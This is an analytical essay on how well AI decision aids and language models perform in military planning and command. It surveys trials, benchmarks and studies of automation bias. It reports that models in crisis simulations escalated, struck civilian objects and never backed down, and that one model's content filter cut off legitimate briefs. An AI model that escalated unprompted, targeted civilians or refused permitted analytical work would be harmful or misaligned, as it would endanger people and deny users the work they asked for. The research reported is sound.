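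Some of the planners the developers interviewed called tactics more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others expected a computer's plans to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. In response, Kott, Budd and colleagues ran an experiment, which they describe in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016). The experiment is older than the article, since *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) cites reports on it from 2002.

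CADET's developers took five brigade attacks from Army exercises, for which staffs had filled in matrices by hand. CADET produced its own matrix from each of the same courses of action, and a retired officer then changed or deleted no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the entries. The developers made two versions of every matrix, one that looked hand-made and one that looked computer-made, by adding spelling mistakes to CADET's work and tidying up the staffs'. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning typical quality at the time. They did not know where any plan came from, and none saw two plans for the same scenario.

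CADET's plans scored an average of 4.2, and the staffs' plans 4.4. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, mostly for a retired officer's review, compared with an estimated 16 for a staff's plan.

That is a fortyfold saving for about the same grade, but the experiment was small and the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nine judges each graded four plans, for a total of 36 grades. If half of those were for the staffs' plans and half for CADET's, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points either way, so the staffs could really have been a point and a half better, or CADET a point better. The plans' appearance may have affected the grades more than whether staffs or CADET produced them. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and about 5 after the developers tidied them without changing the content. That gap is larger than the one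 between the staffs and CADET, though it could also be due to chance.

CADET also relied on the user for the overall strategy, as Kott and colleagues acknowledge, so the commander had made the complex decision before the program started. A judge who sees one plan at a time can't tell whether the program's plans are predictable, which an enemy would learn only by studying many of them.

A less-noticed result supports the engineers who wanted people to make their own plans. CADET's users had trouble understanding its matrices, even though they used the format all the time. Kott and colleagues suspected that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly for presenting someone else's.

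The Army then tried CADET as part of a larger set of aids at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Two teams of eight officers did the same planning, one by hand and one with the aids. The aided team finished much faster, with products of comparable quality. But because only one team used each method, the result could depend heavily on who was on each team.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software teams from several companies and one from the Air Force spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one part of the command process. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, test the tools in simulations and report problems to the developers.

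| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Finding responses to problems such as an enemy target or a friendly aircraft short of fuel | Seven times faster with the tools | Software errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choosing the best available weapon for a target | Ten courses of action in 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with people's, but some plans not viable |
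| DASH-3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action that combine air, sea, space and electronic forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best system, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks, one after another | Five or six assignments in the time of one | No figure in the release |
| DASH, July 2026 | Problems with "no perfect answer" | No figure in the release | No figure in the release |

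In the first trial, a mixed American and Canadian staff produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools as without them, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

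Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave reporters the two DASH-2 times, 16 minutes for the humans and eight seconds for the AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that the AI produced courses of action 400 times as fast. The AI's ten in eight seconds is 1.25 a second, and the humans' three in 16 minutes is 0.003125 a second.

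This ratio combines two advantages, a faster answer and a longer list of options. A commander who wants one set of options gets it in 8 seconds instead of 960, which is 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, gave different figures in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than any headquarters could use.

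The official account of the plans' quality was more positive than Claude's. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a September 2025 release, Henley described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said the same month that some of the plans were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a program that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

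Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, a machine that produces ten plans in eight seconds has about seven valid ones, while people working to the same standard would have about two after 16 minutes. But somebody still has to find the three that won't work, which takes longer than generating the plans did.

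A program that leaves out cloud will do so in every plan it writes, but this consistency can also make its mistakes easy to fix. A single change to the algorithm would have raised that company's 70 per cent to more than 90.

### What 97 per cent measures

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's January 2026 release, that 97 per cent of the best system's courses of action in DASH-3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those made by people. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), which had worried them in earlier trials.

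In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund acknowledged that the comparison had limits. He had deliberately put the American, Canadian and British participants under stress and outside their normal training. They had one hour, and their problems ranged from an ordinary air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked on unclassified substitutes for their familiar classified networks, because clearing new software for those networks might have taken months. Ohlund said that the computer does not forget, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of the 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data that both had received.

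Some of these handicaps would exist in a war too. Wartime staffs are hurried and short of specialists, and an Air Force battle manager may well need help from a Navy destroyer. After DASH-2, a staff sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A program that stores every missile's range would help him. But the unfamiliar computers were a result of the trial's security rules, and a staff using its own consoles might have scored well above 48 per cent.

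The winning system benefited from preparation that a headquarters might struggle to provide. Before the trial, its developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something their program could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this work as the information changed.

DASH-3 did not really test the fault that Claude had described, either. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects as airfield closures or delays. A program can respond correctly when told that an airfield is closed and still choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

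The 97 per cent is also the score of the best system out of several, and a top score usually overstates how good the system is. Suppose seven equally good programs each write 30 plans, and every plan has an 80 per cent chance of being viable. The highest score will average about 90 per cent. Luck can't plausibly turn 48 per cent into 97 unless the evaluators looked at only a handful of plans, so the best system very probably did beat the people it was compared with. But we can learn little about the other systems from the 97 per cent, and it may overstate the winner's ability. It would be fairer to compare the best system with the best human team, or the average system with the average team, and then test the winner on new problems.

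The Air Force itself judged whether the plans were viable, and neither its release nor Breaking Defense's report identifies the evaluators, the criteria or the number of plans. It is also unclear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software, an issue CADET's developers had taken care over two decades earlier.

Even with perfect evaluators, viability is a limited standard. A course of action is viable if the force can carry it out, which means the aircraft have the range and the weapons suit the targets. A viable plan can still be a bad one, since a raid that every aircraft could complete might reveal where the main attack is coming or use up missiles the fleet will need later.

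Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If a machine did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors and nobody checking between steps, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### The trials of 2026

The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026, in a trial called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH. One company's tool recommended what to do about a target, another's ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third's added the supporting forces, such as tankers or jammers. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the three tools.

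In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment and a week later could do five or six in that time with the tools. The release describes a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week, but doesn't give the share that were viable for either people or machines. The people who used the tools also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting behind them. This arrangement helps improve software quickly but is a poor way to measure its performance, because people tend to like tools they helped design. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the early trends resembled those of the previous trials and that the data were still being analyzed.

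The trial in July 2026 tested decisions closer to those the German principle was meant to protect. Veteran operators wrote scenarios in which the rules for using force changed during the battle, and the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent chooses. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that Ohlund wanted the crews to weigh trade-offs when no answer was perfect. The release, published in September, has no figures for speed or quality. It would be harder to calculate a percentage of valid answers for problems like these, since two experts could reject each other's solutions.

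### Working out what the problem is

In mission analysis, a staff works out what a mission requires before it develops courses of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this task in ten fictional crises.

For each crisis, the model received ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and had to write a brief of no more than 3,000 words. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements in all, and another language model checked each brief against them. Its verdicts agreed with those of four qualified planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another.

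In one scenario, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while it prepares plans for regime change in case the president later orders it. The documents contain no instruction for the staff to list this as a problem, but writing a good brief requires noticing that mixing the two operations would support the accusation that the first is a pretext for the second.

The best model got 62 per cent of the requirements right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the briefs contained 58 per cent of the required points that one document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that had to be drawn from several documents, and 33 per cent of those that called for inference. The models did best at listing the limits on the operation (72 per cent) and worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 per cent). Most failures were omissions, but every model's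 briefs also averaged three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed, such as treating a moderately confident report as confirmed. Claude Fable 5.1 also failed in a way that no staff would, because its content filter cut off mid-sentence every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another.

These results fit the NATO classes well, since the models were fairly good where the answer followed from known facts and much weaker where it needed judgement. The results do not show that staffs are better, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison. The experts who drew up the requirements could take their time. There were about 126 requirements per crisis, which leaves about 24 words for each in a 3,000-word brief. A tired brigade staff might not reach 62 per cent either. Several of the tested models already have stronger successors.

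Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that in German simulations of battles between uncrewed fleets, tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. A general-purpose model's score on a military task may therefore understate what software built for that task could do.

### Language models in a crisis

Other researchers have tested language models as national leaders rather than as planners. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

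That study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models, in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the people broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players were unrealistically harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

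The models in both studies are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the tendency to escalate has persisted. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three newer models and counted how often they chose targets that the laws of war protect. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of model may affect how readily its software selects civilian targets.

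In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. He found their reasoning sophisticated, but the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop them from escalating to nuclear use, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever accommodated the other side or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

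Human leaders have backed down in real nuclear crises, most famously when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A player that never considers backing down is missing an important option. Still, a model that plays a president in a game faces no real consequences, and it may be reproducing the crisis fiction and strategic theory it was trained on. People are also bolder in games than in life. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

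The simulations are evidence against giving a general-purpose model control of a war. They are less relevant to whether it can plan a river crossing, because a planner works towards aims that someone else has set. They would matter more if a system that drafts options for a crisis left out de-escalation.

### Predicting what people will do

A commander judging whether an attack in the north is a feint is forecasting human behaviour. Supporters of the German principle often treat this as the part of command machines are least able to do. The strongest evidence against this view comes from outside the armed forces.

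Metaculus is a website where people and programs estimate the probability of future events and are scored once the outcome is known. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025 and was already small in spring 2026.

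Many events in the news depend on what governments, companies and voters decide, so this result makes it hard to argue that machines can't anticipate people. It is still consistent with the argument that some uncertainty remains however much data a commander has, because the professionals faced the same uncertainty and did no better than the machines.

Forecasting for a commander differs from answering an ordinary forecasting question, which has fixed wording and a definite answer, and usually nobody trying to fool the forecasters. An enemy who gets a copy of a commander's program can rehearse deceptions against it thousands of times. A forecaster also only has to estimate how likely a feint is, while the commander has to decide what to do if the estimate is 60 per cent.

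### A test that would settle it

Complex decisions may no longer be beyond machines. Software can fill in the details of a plan about as well as a staff can, and in at least one trial it drafted viable options much more reliably than people working outside their training. Nobody has yet shown that software can take a brigade from a new mission to a sound choice as well as a practised staff can.

A convincing test would begin with the order from the higher headquarters, so that the machine had to work out the problem. The developers would have to freeze their software before anyone wrote the scenarios. The staffs would use their own equipment on the kind of operation they train for, and the machine would get the same raw reports as the staffs. Some scenarios should contain a deception. In others, the mission should stop making sense halfway through, so that the right response is to tell the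 higher headquarters.

Judges would then grade the plans without knowing who had made them, as in the CADET experiment, and the organisers would publish the criteria and every system's score. The organisers would need far more gradings than CADET's developers had. If the grades varied as much as CADET's did, they would need about 250 independent gradings for each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference.

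Grades are still only opinions, so the organisers should also play out each plan against human opponents who can act freely. Those opponents should face the same software repeatedly to find out whether it is predictable.

The judges should assess separately whether the plan would work and whether its aim was worth the expected losses. They could probably agree reasonably well on the first question, but experienced commanders might split evenly on the second, for example over whether a town is worth losing a battalion. The machine's choice would then match half of them either way, so its grade would not show whether it had chosen well.

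## Do people decide better with an aid

Tolk and Kunde wanted commanders to use machines rather than compete with them. Software that matched a staff at planning would not by itself refute this principle, whose supporters expect a commander with an aid to decide better than either would alone. In most experiments, people do better with an aid than without one, but the pair does better than the aid alone much less often.

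### Reasons beside the verdict

The US Navy set up its programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf. The captain of the USS Stark did not fire on an aircraft he thought harmless, and sailors died when it attacked. The USS Vincennes later shot down an airliner.

Contacts like these are as ambiguous as the ones Chalmers described for Canadian frigates. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) estimate in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that an officer with complete information would weigh about a dozen clues for each contact, often while judging several aircraft at once.

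Experienced officers struggled with this in early tests. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later.

The researchers studied how these officers reasoned before designing an aid for them. In 87 per cent of exchanges about the situation, officers matched what they saw to something they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain the evidence. Earlier aids had mostly calculated an optimal answer, which did not suit either way of reasoning.

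For quick matching, one TADMUS display plotted a contact's height and distance over time, along with the range of its likely weapons and of the ship's own. Another showed the ship's planned responses as bars along a distance scale. A moving pointer marked the contact's position, so officers could see when to send a warning or start jamming, and which steps they had already taken.

A third display, called "basis for assessment", was for contacts that fitted no pattern. It listed the evidence for and against the contact being a threat, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to reach either conclusion. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it was armed, which the captain could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

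Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, give two main reasons for building systems that advise commanders rather than decide for them. People tend to form a few explanations from early reports and find it hard to add more, even when later reports contradict them. And an officer who sees only the instruction "engage" has to work out the reasons for it before being willing to give the order. Officers who tried early versions of the system also wanted access to the raw data before deciding to fire.

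The aid's summary display labelled each contact a threat or a non-threat, and its response display named the next action. But officers could see the reasons beside these verdicts.

### Eight command teams

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) tested an early version of the aid on eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Every team played four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, two using the Navy's existing displays alone and two with the aid added.

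Five independent experts had judged which contacts mattered most. Teams named significantly more of those contacts with the aid at the early and middle checks, but there was no difference by the late check, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the aid were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, but no more likely to warn contacts or illuminate them with radar. They spent less time asking each other for basic data.

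This is good evidence that an aid can improve people's decisions, and it comes from experienced officers doing something close to their real job. It doesn't show whether officers with the aid did better than the aid would have done alone, because the researchers never ran a scenario with only the aid. They also didn't plant errors in the aid to see who would catch them.

They also could not measure how much each display contributed. Officers rated the list of evidence highly, but they spent most of their time on the quick displays in the upper half of the screen. The improvement may therefore have come more from a good picture of the aircraft's path than from the listed evidence for and against.

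*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan for a final experiment in which eight six-person teams would receive both the aid and special training, and eight would receive neither. This comparison can show that the aid and training work together, but not how much of the benefit comes from the software.

### Missed events and wrong prompts

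Automation bias leads people to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem that the machine failed to report, and commission errors, in which they follow the machine when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that people without an aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as cause for alarm about modern cockpits.

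In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulator for a little over an hour and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a monitor that gave them instructions, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that their gauges were always right.

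| Events | Right responses with the monitor | Right responses without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total.)

The aided students did better overall but much worse where the monitor failed. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on those where it failed. If each event with a monitor failure had mattered more than 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one, the unaided students would have done better overall.

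A student who always followed the monitor would have scored 88. Students who also used their own judgement averaged 88.7, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. Students with the monitor clearly did better than students without it, but it's hard to say that they did better than the monitor would have done alone.

The students underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent on each measure, so overrating it does not explain their errors. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six wrong prompts.

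In a follow-up study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

Mary Cummings studied a military version of the problem, in which an operator redirects Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to a target that has just appeared. Cummings and Guerlain write in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the computer can safely discard missiles that lack the fuel or the right warhead, a tedious search when a single strike could involve 128 missiles. Choosing the best of the remaining missiles is less safe to automate, because the operator may know that intelligence expects another target soon and want to save a particular missile for it.

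Sixty-four students made retargeting decisions from printed mock-ups of the screen. One version showed only the data, and the other also highlighted suggested missiles. The experiment revealed a potential for automation bias, and Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation doesn't necessarily improve performance. Their design automated the choice of missile as little as possible. Students working on paper are a poor guide to how trained missile operators decide, but the comparison isolates the effect of adding a recommendation to the data, which TADMUS did not.

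### Cadets, officers and the public

People also reject good advice when it comes from an algorithm, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make a staff officer worse at using an aid, if it gives confidence without experience of the aid's mistakes.

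Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

The academy teaches cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets also took the test in May 2025, whereas the public had taken it by mid-2023, and in between many people had learned from chatbots that a fluent answer can be false.

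Paul Lushenko has surveyed American military samples about their attitudes to AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, his 2024 study with Sparrow and another from 2025 found that respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Wood and colleagues also cite Lushenko's 2026 study of AI's effect on strategic-level decisions in the US military. His surveys suggest that officers do not start out credulous, but Skitka's students were also sceptical of their monitor and followed it anyway. An attitude survey can't measure how often officers will catch a wrong recommendation.

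### Losing the picture and the skill

Someone who only watches a machine work may know too little to take over when it fails. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Woods's chip designer had this problem with the last five wires. Cummings and Guerlain see the same risk for missile operators, who don't compare missiles themselves if the computer goes straight to a recommendation.

In laboratory control tasks, people have had the most trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated aids. Complacency and automation bias have also appeared with less automated aids.

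The aid in Skitka's experiment did not free students' attention for the wider situation, which is the least designers hope an aid will do. Students with the monitor did no better at the steering task they had to do at the same time, and they found the work just as hard.

The TADMUS results suggest the opposite. Officers using the Navy's ordinary displays periodically lost track of the situation because they had too much to remember, and the aid stored that information for them. An aid that shows what a contact has been doing can improve situation awareness, while one that shows only a recommended action may reduce it.

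Skill fades over months or years, so experiments that last a day or less can't test Woods's worry that people who use an aid will lose their skill. A headquarters could test for this by switching the aid off in some exercises and comparing the results with those from the year before.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses the question that TADMUS left open. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

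| Comparison | Average *g* for the pair |
| --- | --- |
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better one, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Against the better one, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, the aid helped people, but people and the aid together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on classifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

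In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most military aids work. When choosing from fixed options, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). When creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better on average (+0.19), though that difference could have been chance. If this carries over to headquarters, an aid may be more useful for helping a staff draft a course of action than for recommending one for approval.

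The AI in these experiments is now old. Better systems will outperform their users more often, and pairs of people and AI did badly when the AI was better than the person. But most participants were new to the AI they were using.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, human–AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (+0.30), but with explanations and no feedback, the pairs did clearly worse than the better one alone (−0.31).

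The positive figure comes from few results, and its margin of error includes zero. No study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can learn to resist a persuasive explanation only by finding out when it was wrong.

Missile crews can get such feedback from a simulator within minutes, but campaign planners seldom get it at all.

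People can also reach their own answer separately and then combine it with the machine's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone. The two made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This is another reason to withhold an aid's answer until its users have recorded their own. Combining answers would be harder if each were a 40-page plan, because two plans can't be averaged.

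### When review makes a good aid worse

A simple calculation shows why a reviewer can help a weak aid and harm a strong one. Let p be the probability that the aid is right. The reviewer wrongly overturns a fraction f of its right answers and corrects a fraction c of its wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Suppose the reviewer overturns 5 per cent of the right answers (f = 0.05) and corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones (c = 0.4). These figures are invented, but they are close to the results for the students in Skitka's study, who erred on about 6 per cent of the correct prompts and corrected about 47 per cent of the monitor's failures.

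| Aid alone | Aid with reviewer | Review pays if a missed error costs more than this many times a wrongly overturned answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78.5% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 84.0% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 1.1 |
| 97% | 93.4% | 4.0 |
| 99% | 94.5% | 12.4 |

In a hundred decisions, the aid that is right 97 per cent of the time makes three mistakes. The reviewer corrects 1.2 of them on average, but also changes 4.85 of the 97 right answers to wrong ones. Review lowers accuracy once the aid's own accuracy, p, exceeds c / (c + f), where c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right answers the reviewer makes wrong. That threshold is about 89 per cent here. However accurate the aid becomes, this reviewer keeps the pair's accuracy below 95 per cent.

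The last column matters because some mistakes are worse than others. When an aid proposes targets, a reviewer who rejects a real missile launcher may let it escape and fire, and one who approves a school may cause children to die. A commander who thinks the second mistake is more than four times as bad should keep the reviewer at 97 per cent. When the aid is choosing which depot sends the shells, the two mistakes are probably about equally bad, and the commander should drop the reviewer.

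As aids improve, the claim that human review makes decisions more accurate weakens, and its supporters have to rely more on how serious the remaining mistakes are. They can also point out that the aid's accuracy, p, is not fixed. If the enemy changed tactics and p fell from 97 to 50 per cent, the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 67.5 per cent. If more than about 17 per cent of all decisions were made in such conditions, review would improve accuracy overall, even if all mistakes were equally serious. An army that expects a clever enemy could reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions in normal conditions in return for this protection.

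A more accurate aid may also change how people review it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The mistakes a good aid still makes may also be harder to spot. If c, the share of the aid's errors that the reviewer catches, falls to 0.1 and f, the share of correct answers wrongly overruled, stays the same, then reviewing an aid that is 97 per cent accurate is worthwhile only when a missed error does at least 16 times as much harm as a wrongly overruled answer. A reviewer who approves everything has an f and c of zero and leaves accuracy at 97 per cent. On an ordinary day this produces more correct decisions than careful review, but it gives no protection when the aid makes a serious error.

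The calculation also assumes that each decision has a right answer. Experienced commanders would not agree on whether a town is worth a battalion, so a higher p does not settle who should make that choice.

### Better reviewers

In the follow-up by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong prompt) but not omission errors (missing an event when no prompt came). That strengthens the case for having someone check a sample of what the aid has left out.

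Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful to begin with, in which case a new rule about who signs for a decision would not make other people more careful.

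CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, and it recommends keeping designs consistent when systems change. Wording may matter too, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people responded differently to an aid when they read that it was highly competent. A label such as "validated" on a screen could lower both f and c.

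Putting more information on the screen does not reliably help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing the AI's explanations or its confidence. The TADMUS list of evidence against a threat may work better than an ordinary explanation because it gives the officer a reason to disagree, but the Navy's experiment could not isolate its effect. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that adding feedback could help. Johnston and colleagues designed training that included a form of feedback, in which teams could replay a scenario on the aid afterwards and pause where they had gone wrong.

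An army could also have people review fewer answers. Suppose the aid that gets 97 of every 100 answers right marks its ten most doubtful ones, and two of its three mistakes are among them. A reviewer who checks only those ten brings the total to 97.4 right answers, compared with 93.4 after checking all 100. This works only if the aid's mistakes tend to be among the answers it marks as doubtful, and an enemy using deception would try to cause mistakes that the aid rates with high confidence.

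### A trial for armed forces

To find out whether aids improve military decisions, an armed force would have to test staffs alone, the aid alone and the two together on the same problems. TADMUS did not test an aid alone, and the other experiments used students rather than officers. The organisers would report f and c separately, because a single accuracy score can fail to show that a reviewer catches terrible mistakes but makes many trivial ones. Before the trial, commanders would have to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

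A trial of a decision aid should last months and give officers real practice with it. Half the officers, chosen at random, would learn the right answer after each case. At the end, all of them would work without the aid for a while, and comparing them with a group that had never used it would show how much skill they had lost.

Such a trial needs many decisions because the aid is rarely wrong. If officers catch about 40 per cent of the aid's errors (c = 0.4), measuring that share to within ten percentage points requires some 92 errors. An aid that is right 97 per cent of the time takes about 3,000 decisions to make that many, or 30 for each of 100 officers. Planting extra errors would reduce the number of decisions needed, but officers who keep finding errors will start looking for them, and the trial would overstate how many they would catch in a war.

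## Does human approval remain a decision at wartime speed

Officers in a trial know that nobody will die if they approve a bad recommendation. Real operations put people under pressure that a trial can't, but the records are patchy and many are secret. Two of the best-documented cases are air-defence failures from 1988 and 2003, which official inquiries examined.

### The Vincennes and a correct system

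On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military jets also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system recorded its data, so the US Navy's inquiry could compare what the system measured with what the crew told the captain. Aegis had tracked an aircraft that sent a civilian identification code and climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. The crew reported an F-14 fighter and, shortly before the captain fired, said it was descending towards the ship.

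A sailor had pointed the identification equipment at the airport and left it there after the airliner had flown on. The inquiry thought this probably explained the first mistake, because the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor also looked for the flight in a civil timetable and missed it. The second mistake was harder to explain, because several people in the room believed the aircraft was descending. The inquiry suggested "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data". Later analysts pointed out that the network had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got the wrong height.

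Investigators mostly blamed overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), but the display also contributed. The large screens in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's height, so somebody had to read it from a small display and compare it with an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing. This is partly why the TADMUS aid plotted height over time.

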